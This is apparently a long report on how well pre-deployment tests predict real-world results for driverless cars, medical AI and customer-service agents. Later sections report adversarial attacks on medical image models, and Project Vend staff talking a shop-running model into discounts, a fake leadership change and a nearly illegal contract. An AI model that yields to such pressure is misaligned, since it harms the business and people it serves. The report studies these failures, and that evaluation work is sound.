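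Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human comparison group, a reduction of 82%. Waymo's rate is based on about 180 crashes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78. Waymo had three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human rate is exactly right.

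The human crash rate is less certain than Waymo's. Waymo estimates it from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the estimate to account for the roughly one in three that people never report.

In *Rise of the machines*, an independent IIHS preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each one. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

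For injury crashes, the IIHS figures give a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's 82%, but the two analyses use very different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues arrive at 1.27 for the wider urban area. The reduction in that city is then either 90% or 76%. For crashes of all severities, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes. The overall finding that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers looks secure, but the size of the benefit in any one city depends heavily on which drivers they are compared with.

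### Did the tests see it coming?

The simulations did best at predicting which kinds of crash would nearly disappear. In the reconstructed crashes, Waymo's software always avoided a collision when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, but not always when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that most of its remaining crashes would begin with someone else's mistake. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) had similar results. It covered 6.1 million miles driven with trained staff at the wheel, and simulated what the car would have done if they hadn't taken over. Rear-end collisions are among the most common human crashes, but the software rear-ended another vehicle only once, in simulation.

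On the road, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. Waymo's injury figures to June 2026 have a similar shape:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
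| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

In simulation, the software avoided 82% of fatal crashes as responder, and on roads its injury crash rate is 82% below the human rate. The match is a coincidence and doesn't show that simulation predicted the size of the improvement. The first figure is a share of a few dozen real crashes that killed someone, while the second compares injury crashes per mile across all driving on city streets.

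The pre-launch test supported a more specific claim, that the software was as good as an attentive driver. Neither road study tests that claim, because both compare Waymo with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively.

One company's success is also weak evidence that the tests predict performance on roads. Cruise, Waymo's main rival at the time, had also judged its cars ready for the streets. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed significantly more often per mile in San Francisco than the human benchmark, while Waymo's crashed less often. The mileage was small, under a million miles for Cruise and about a million for Waymo. Each company had set its own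 standard for readiness, so the city had no common score that could have warned it which company's cars would crash more often.

Independent examiners can give different driving systems the same test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed 6 of 14 required skills and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. A test like this can clearly distinguish a poor system from a good one. But nobody should put a system with that score on public roads, so we may never learn how accurate its predicted crash rate is. This problem affects the whole field, because if tests keep poor systems off the road, those systems never build up a road record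 to correlate with their scores.

### How many miles would be enough?

Why not skip the staging and simply drive? Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, answered this in *Driving to Safety*. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, it would have to cover

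$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% is far harder, because that takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are now close to the first figure, but that figure assumes no deaths. A single death, whoever was at fault, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test its fatality rate statistically. It also pools miles driven by many versions of its software, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. If one update made the car worse in some rare situation, hundreds of millions of earlier miles would be little help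 in detecting it.

Less severe crashes are more common, so road evidence about them accumulates faster, as the confidence intervals above show. But that evidence still comes only after the cars are carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe before launch through road driving alone and would need other methods, including simulation and staged tests.

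### What the staging left out

Waymo has published a rough measure of how much its scenario library missed. Before the San Francisco launch, Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over on real roads. The library didn't cover 106 of them, or 25%. Nearly half of these involved an ordinary event, a vehicle leaving a parking space or driveway, but in ways the library didn't include. Waymo added the missing scenes. The strongest argument for its approach is probably that the library keeps growing as real driving reveals cases that nobody thought to stage.

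Collision tests are not designed to measure some failures. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also struck her. The car stopped, then dragged her underneath it as it tried to pull over. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further, and that this crash was enough to reduce public confidence and shut the programme down. Waymo's published method scores whether the car hits someone and how badly the impact is likely to injure them, so a test of that kind would have ended before the dragging began.

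Other failures cause no crash, so crash statistics miss them too and count those miles as safe. In autumn 2025, school officials in Austin reported that Waymo cars were illegally driving past school buses that had stopped with lights flashing to let children on or off. Waymo changed its software in November, but the school district reported further violations, and the company issued a recall in December. A stopped bus is easy to stage, so the episode is evidence against the particular tests Waymo had run, including whatever it used to check the first repair, more than against staging in general.

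The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 would have been much harder to stage. It put out traffic lights across the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. The software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late. A test with one car and one dark signal could have gone perfectly, because the failure appeared only when hundreds of cars needed help from a limited number of people at the same time.

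People also interfere with driverless cars on purpose. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise one. An adaptive adversary needed very little equipment here. Somebody worked out what the car does when an object blocks its view, and other people copied the trick. Since then, crowds there and in Los Angeles have set Waymo cars on fire. Waymo's scenario library comes mainly from crashes and near-crashes between people who were trying to get somewhere, so there was little reason for it to include deliberate interference.

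### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

A milder kind of exploitation could matter more, because it requires no malice. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, treats crossing the road as a game of chicken. The pedestrian and the driver both want to go first, but both would rather give way than collide. The game has two stable outcomes, in which either one goes and the other waits. Pedestrians now often wait, partly because they can't be sure a driver has seen them or is willing to stop.

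An example with invented numbers shows how a cautious car changes a pedestrian's decision to step into the road. Suppose a pedestrian loses 1 unit by waiting and 1,000 by being hit. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below 0.1%. If one human driver in a hundred would fail to stop, the expected loss from stepping out is 10 units, so the pedestrian waits. If a driverless car would fail to stop only once in 100,000 times, the expected loss is 0.01 units, so the pedestrian walks. Stepping out works better as cars get safer, and works best once everyone knows about it.

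Millard-Ball expected this to slow cars in busy districts and perhaps make streets more pedestrian-oriented. The prediction could fail if pedestrians doubt that the sensors have seen them, if police enforce crossing rules, or if companies program their cars to yield slightly less often. But the reasoning still poses a problem for any test with a dummy, because the dummy crosses at a set time whatever the car's reputation, while a city's pedestrians may learn from thousands of encounters and start crossing differently.

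Waymo's crash record doesn't show whether people have started stepping out in front of driverless cars more often, as Millard-Ball predicted. Its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human rate would produce, but that could be true whether people behave as they always did or step out constantly and the cars always stop. The closest thing to field evidence in the crash data is the one simulated rear-end strike in Waymo's 2020 data, which happened because another driver cut in front of the car and braked at once. The company described this as "consistent with antagonistic motive". It was a single event in 6.1 million miles, and Waymo was counting collisions. Testing Millard-Ball's prediction would require counting how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars on the same streets, and measuring how much time each kind of car loses.

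## Did medical AI do in clinics what it did in the laboratory?

Patients and doctors mostly want medical AI to work, so when it does worse in a clinic than in its tests, the reason is rarely that someone tried to make it fail. The tests were easier in other ways. Testers may have picked clear scans with confirmed diagnoses, or shown them to a radiologist who had no other work waiting. They may have tested a chatbot on a written case that lists every relevant symptom, when a real patient might leave out the one that matters most.

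### Computer marks on mammograms

The medical AI with the longest record is computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a CAD system called ImageChecker in June 1998. The FDA (1998) reported that in the manufacturer's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms, ImageChecker raised the share of cancers that radiologists detected from about 80% to almost 88%. The radiologist was supposed to read each mammogram unaided, then switch on the marks and look at those places again. About half of the cancers that radiologists missed had visible signs they had overlooked, so prompting them to look again seemed likely to help.

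Laboratory tests also showed that detection software could increase false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 from women whose cancer had appeared after a mammogram was judged normal. They identified cancer in 42% of readings with the software and 32% without it. But all 19 also recalled more women for further examination when they used the software, and false alarms rose from 17% to 24%.

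That trade-off looks good if cancer is common. A quarter of the test cases had cancer, and the software produced only about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer caught. In ordinary screening, about five women in 1,000 have cancer. If the software changed readings there by the same percentages, then for every 2,000 women screened it would catch about one more cancer and recall about 140 more healthy women.

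The results in clinics were similar. Researchers later examined the records of 43 American facilities, seven of which had adopted ImageChecker by 2002. At those seven, the biopsy rate rose by 20%, while the number of cancers detected barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. The researchers estimated that the software led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer. The recall figure is close to 140 partly by luck, since the laboratory cases were unusually hard cancers. Still, anyone who had reweighted the laboratory results by how rare cancer is could have predicted roughly how many false alarms there would be for each additional cancer.

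It was harder to tell whether the software helped radiologists find more cancers, because only 156 women at those facilities developed cancer after it was introduced. Radiologists caught 84% of these cancers, up from 80% before, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 77% to 89%. The data were therefore consistent with both the FDA's 88% and no benefit.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) had enough data to answer the question. It compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection (CAD) to 129,807 that they read without it. The mammograms were read between 2003 and 2009 and were linked to 3,159 cancers.

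| Evidence | Cancers caught, without and with CAD | False alarms, without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test with 19 radiologists | 32%, 42% | 17%, 24% |
| Seven US facilities, before and after adoption | 80%, 84% | 10%, 13% |
| Lehman and colleagues, 66 US facilities | 87%, 85% | 9%, 8% |

Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women with or without computer-aided detection (CAD) software. With CAD, they found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become dangerous. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, which suggests that lack of practice doesn't explain the results. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of screening mammograms for patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and it was costing the country more than $400 million a year.

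Lehman and colleagues note that the early laboratory studies measured whether the program could mark cancers on selected mammograms. It could, but a mark helps only if the radiologist acts on it. Even on the most optimistic estimate of its benefit, the program would make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each cancer that the radiologist would otherwise have missed. Radiologists who dismiss thousands of false marks will probably dismiss some correct ones too.

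CAD may also have done harm when it failed to mark a tumour. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) was 83% with it and 90% without it. An earlier experiment had found that radiologists were less likely to report some visible tumours if the software hadn't marked them, as though they took the lack of a mark to mean there was no cancer. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the result for the 107 radiologists, a subgroup of those studied. These radiologists often used CAD at one site and not at another, so differences between the sites could partly explain the gap.

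CAD software looked useless as an addition to a single American reader, but it looked adequate as a replacement for the second reader in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using CAD with two readers in a randomised trial of 31,057 women. The single reader with CAD caught 198 of 227 cancers and the pair caught 199, though the single reader recalled slightly more women.

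### The laboratory effect

Radiologists read differently in a study than in the clinic. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had already judged in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. They had performed significantly better in the clinic, and had differed less from one another there. Perhaps people take less care when no patient is waiting for the answer. Whatever the cause, this matters for tests of software, because software has more room to help radiologists who are reading worse than they usually do.

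Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found the opposite. Ten Australian readers each reread 200 of their own past cases, and as a group they tended to score higher in the test than they had in the clinic. Soh and colleagues suggest that readers in the earlier research did better in the clinic because they had extra information there, such as ultrasound images.

The study's design probably favoured the test over the clinic, though. The researchers tried to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed the clinical detection rate at about 50% before the test began. Most specialists would beat 50% on a second attempt. Five other readers who read one of these sets twice caught 70% of the cancers each time.

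Agreement is a more informative measure. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the test readings and the original clinical ones was 0.69 to 0.73. But when the five other readers read the same images twice under identical conditions, agreement between their two readings was only 0.77. Much of the difference between laboratory and clinic therefore came from readers' ordinary inconsistency. Agreement was lowest when the readers couldn't see a woman's earlier mammograms.

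Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Soh and colleagues put the usual rate at about seven cancers per 1,000 women, but one in ten cases in their test was a cancer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped a set of cases into radiologists' everyday work, where cancer is rare, and presented the same set in a laboratory session where half the women had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in everyday work and 12% in the laboratory.

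This effect of *prevalence*, the share of people who have a disease, is psychological. There is also an arithmetical effect, which would apply even to a machine that never gets bored. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

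where PPV stands for positive predictive value and specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader correctly clears. With the sensitivity of 85.3% and specificity of 91.6% that Lehman and colleagues measured for readings with CAD, the PPV is 53% if one woman in ten has cancer and 5% if five in 1,000 do. Testers can correct for the arithmetic with this formula. They can't correct for the psychology so easily, because it changes the sensitivity itself, and the experiments disagree about whether laboratory conditions make readers better or worse overall.

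### Eye photographs in Thailand and sepsis alerts in Michigan

On archived photographs, Google's software detected diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, about as well as specialists did. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied its use in eleven Thai clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. The software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly. As a precaution, the developers had set the software to reject unclear images, but some patients then faced a trip to a distant specialist even though their eyes might be healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed screening.

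A test that uses only gradable photographs can't detect any of this. Diagnostic accuracy carried over to clinics better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) followed 7,651 Thai patients. The software caught 91% of patients with sight-threatening disease, while specialists who checked the same photographs caught 85%. Their false-alarm rates were about the same.

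Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model meant to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found that it predicted sepsis poorly. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model would have raised an alarm in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

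When the researchers also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, inside Epic's range. So the gap may depend largely on the cutoff time they chose. By the time sepsis has set in, doctors have often ordered tests and antibiotics, and a model that uses those orders as inputs can predict what the doctors already suspect. Its score is then accurate but too late to help. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

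### Chatbots and the people who consult them

With language models, much of the drop in performance occurs in the exchange between the model and the person asking for help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,298 people in Britain a written medical scenario and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

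When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone were right about where to seek care 56% of the time, while their users were right less than 45% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The transcripts show why users didn't get the full benefit of what the models knew. People often began with only some of their symptoms, and the models didn't always ask for the rest. The models also tended to suggest more than one condition, and users had to guess which was correct. A medical exam question avoids both problems because the examiner has already selected the facts. Harvard Catalyst's *How Good Are AI ‘Clinicians’ at Medical Conversations?* similarly reports that models do impressively on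 exams but worse in realistic conversations.

Bean, Payne and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with language models playing the patient, as tests of customer-service agents often do. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in about 60% of cases, far more often than people did, and their results varied less. They also predicted poorly which conversations would go wrong for people. A language model that has read the scenario tends to pass on the details clearly and understand the reply, so these tests leave out the step where people failed.

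The three models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. A newer model that asks better questions might close part of the gap, but a higher exam score alone wouldn't show that it had. The participants' situation was also staged to some extent, because they were healthy people reading about somebody else's illness. Real patients know how they feel, which could help them, but they may also be frightened or in pain.

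One response is to make simulated patients less helpful. In *MedPI* (2026), a benchmark for medical conversations, simulated patients get confused by jargon, grow anxious when the AI doctor has a poor manner, and hold back on intrusive questions until they trust it. *MedPI* argues that this makes the test more valid, because the model has to clarify and adapt. GPT-5 was among the better models on core medical competence but still fell far short of what safe use would require. The argument is plausible, and such patients are clearly a harder target than a complete case summary. But lifelike behaviour is only a reason to expect the scores to carry over to real patients, not evidence that they do. Bean, Payne and colleagues' simulated patients probably seemed lifelike too, and the researchers discovered their weakness only by running real people through the same scenarios.

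Benchmark questions are also a selected sample. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that children and older adults accounted for less than 11% of the questions in consumer health benchmarks, though they account for more than half of clinical encounters. Managing chronic disease made up 5.5% of questions, against 39% of visits to American doctors' offices. If a model answered 60% of chronic disease questions well and 90% of all others, it would score 88% on the benchmarks' mix of questions but 78% on a mix that matched the doctors' offices. People may ask chatbots about different things than they take to a doctor, so the right mix for testing a chatbot could differ from both.

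### Were the 300,000 interactions real?

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues cite a much larger study as evidence of the gap between tests and real use. They write that models with strong benchmark performance still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 "real interactions" in a medical setting. But those interactions also seem to have been a staged exercise.

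The study they cite, Hippocratic AI's *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, evaluated a phone agent that gives patients information and follows up on their care but doesn't diagnose. The company's own summary (Bhimani, 2025) reports that 6,234 American clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, evaluated 307,038 calls. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes what is evidently the same exercise, with slightly different totals. It says that the clinicians talked to the agent themselves, before deployment, and flagged safety concerns. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* now reports more than 725,000 "test calls" by clinicians.

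Nurses make cooperative patients because they know which symptoms are relevant and can describe them clearly, which members of the public failed to do in the British study. But these nurses were also harder to please than most patients, since they were looking for errors and could recognise them. The calls are therefore weak evidence of how often the agent would fail with real patients, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

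The test calls are better evidence of improvement between versions. The share of correct advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 96.8%, 98.8% and finally 99.4%. The share of advice that could have caused severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to zero. The developer used the errors clinicians found to improve the next version, which clinicians then tested in the same way, so some of the gain may be specific to the kinds of calls clinicians make. Even if all 307,000 calls had tested the final version and found no severe errors, the true rate could still be about one per 100,000 calls, by the rule of three. Bhimani writes that more than 95% of patient calls can now run on "auto-pilot", so the company could collect the missing evidence by having clinicians audit a random sample of real calls.

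### Trials where the promise held

AI has done well when researchers tested it in ordinary care. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram, while two read each high-risk one and could also see the AI's marks. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that using AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

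Finding more cancers at screening doesn't by itself show that AI helps patients. Some of the extra early tumours in the CAD data, for example, may have been harmless. A stricter measure is how many women develop a cancer between screenings that the screening should have caught. Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the group screened with AI and 1.76 in the group screened without it, which met the trial's goal of showing that AI was no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

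In Kenya, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI tested a language model that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of likely mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Reviewing doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. At first the clinicians ignored many of the warnings, and the benefit came after Penda changed the tool and coached its staff. Patients' reports of recovery didn't differ significantly between the two groups, so the study is stronger evidence of better decisions than of better health. OpenAI had an interest in the result.

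Both projects measured how clinicians and software performed together on the patients who happened to come in, and compared the results with those of a group treated at the same time without AI. They also decided in advance what the software would do in daily work. MASAI used it to decide how much attention each mammogram got, instead of marking every image and leaving the radiologist to dismiss nearly all the marks. Doctors call studies run under ordinary conditions *pragmatic trials*, and other tests of AI could use some of their methods.

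Conversational systems are at an earlier stage of testing. Google's AMIE, a chatbot that had shown promise with simulated patients, has taken medical histories by text from 100 real patients before their urgent-care appointments at an American academic hospital. The study had no comparison group, so it can show whether such conversations are workable and reveal obvious dangers, but not whether patients do better with them.

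### When somebody wants the wrong diagnosis

Some people have reasons to deceive a medical AI. Finlayson and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, point to American billing, where a doctor or hospital may earn more if an insurer's software accepts a particular diagnosis. They showed that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could reverse a model's answer.

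Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, built software that adds lung tumours to CT scans or removes them. The altered scans fooled three radiologists and a diagnostic program. With a hospital's permission, the researchers also planted a small device in its network and intercepted scans sent from the CT machine. These demonstrations don't show how often anyone attempts such attacks in practice.

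A patient could do a simpler version of this without any equipment. Once people learn which answers get them an earlier appointment or a particular drug, some will give those answers to a triage chatbot, as some already do with receptionists and doctors. MASAI couldn't have measured this, because a woman having a mammogram can't influence the score and has no reason to try. A chatbot that relies on what patients tell it would need a test in which some patients lie.

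## Do agents that succeed with simulated customers and websites succeed with real ones?

Like medical chatbots, customer-service agents depend on what people choose to tell them. These agents are language models that can also act, for example by looking up an order or issuing a refund. Developers mostly test them on simulated users, because hiring people to hold thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. Some researchers have repeated these tests with people, and others have had agents run real shops, fill in real web forms and submit an app. The simulated scores were usually too high, but some tests greatly understated what the agents could do.

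### Inside a customer-service test

Much of this research uses *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test from the company Sierra. It has two imaginary businesses, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each has a database of customers and orders, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy that the agent must follow. A second language model plays the customer, using instructions that the agent can't see.

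In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also described in the instructions as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". When the conversation ends, a program checks that the bottle's return is the only change in the database and that the agent's messages contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The check is quick and consistent, but it can pass an agent that broke the policy, for instance by returning the bottle before Davis confirmed.

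Yao and colleagues also measured consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61^8), so GPT-4o must have been far more reliable on some tasks than on others. A company would want to know which tasks an agent does reliably before giving it real requests.

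### People in place of the simulator

An agent's score depends partly on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two developers used different simulated customers, a gap of about nine points could easily make the worse agent look better.

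They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how many times out of five, from zero to five, the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. This selection set the average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, so the overall error was only about five percentage points.

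That error is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderate tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator but 39.0% with people.

Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks is probably luck. If the agent's true success rate on a task was 30%, it would fail all five runs about 17% of the time, and the researchers would class the task among the hardest. Any new set of runs, with people or with the same simulator, would then tend to have a higher success rate. Luck is a weaker explanation for the results on the moderate tasks. Repeat runs there should have moved towards the agent's average for all shop tasks, about 68%, but the rate with people went down. Each level contained only three tasks, though, so the sizes of these errors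 may differ elsewhere.

The agent also succeeded more often with white Americans who spoke Standard American English (50.6%) than with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The gap was wider among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%. Differences between the countries were small enough to be due to chance. A single correction to the simulated score therefore wouldn't work, because the simulator can be roughly right about one group and badly wrong about another.

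A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compared 451 people with 31 simulators on all 165 tasks. It used a newer agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models used as simulators made the agent look better than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode".

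The transcripts show differences between simulated customers and people that may explain this. A simulated customer tends to open with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a person might only ask for help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. When unhappy, people were more likely to blame the agent, whereas simulated customers often suggested another way to proceed.

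These habits affect which faults a developer will find. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, and judged who was responsible for each failure. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with human customers. The customer alone was at fault in 40% and 62%, respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and might never prepare it for a customer who leaves out half the request.

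Making the simulator more difficult, as some medical tests now do, doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Zhou and colleagues tried four models that developers had trained to imitate users or human conversation. The agent scored lower with these models than with people, but apparently because the models were bad at following their instructions. When the researchers told another simulator to behave more like their human participants, some of its habits became more lifelike, but the agent's success rates with it moved further from those with people. Seshadri and colleagues, however, told simulators to be less polite, and this reduced the error for the groups where it had been largest.

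Even the human results come from a staged exercise, in which participants followed written instructions and had no refund of their own at stake. Each study also focused mainly on one agent, so the studies don't establish whether simulators rank different agents correctly.

### When the automatic check is wrong

Zhou and colleagues also asked their participants whether the agent had completed the task. They said yes in 71% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures, and in 67% of those it had marked as successes. The check therefore barely predicted whether a customer would think the task was complete.

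Customers can be wrong too, since someone told that a refund is on its way can't check the database. But Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks, such as official answers that contradicted the airline's policy. When they removed those tasks, the average chance of five successes in a row, across 13 models, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Other errors inflated scores. *Measurement Without Validity* reports that an agent taking no action passed 38% of the airline tasks, presumably because the right response to many requests is to refuse and leave the database unchanged. GPT-4o passed about 35% in 2024. The same set of tasks could therefore roughly halve the apparent reliability of capable agents and still rank an agent that does nothing above a leading model.

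Agents with similar average scores can also respond differently to pressure. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar consistency scores on the corrected airline tasks. But Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in during the 13 tasks where the simulated customer pushed for an exception to the policy.

### A vending machine in simulation and in an office

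Real customers can keep pressuring an agent for weeks and tell each other which tactics work. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has had models run the same kind of business in simulation and in real life, so the results can be compared.

In the Vending-Bench simulation, a model runs a vending machine for an imaginary year, choosing the stock, setting prices and bargaining with suppliers. The second version added hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

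Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop that opened in the company's San Francisco office in spring 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month. The Decoder reports that the model sold goods below cost, let staff talk it into discounts and free items, and turned down $100 for a product worth $15. The shop's net worth fell after the model bought a large number of metal cubes, recovered briefly, then dropped sharply again.

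By December the business was doing much better. The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared and that the shop had expanded to New York and London. It was now run by newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, which could always see what each item had cost and could collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that made the model research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

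Another change, adding a second model as chief executive, probably did little good. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive also approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649 against a quarterly target of $15,000 and miscalculated the shortfall by about $64.

The customers had also changed. Anthropic acknowledges that profits improved partly because staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts. The improvement therefore overstates how much better the agent had become at refusing discounts. Some staff had moved on to other tricks. One convinced the model that a colleague had won an election for chief executive. Another nearly got it to sign a contract for future deliveries of onions, a type of contract that American law bans.

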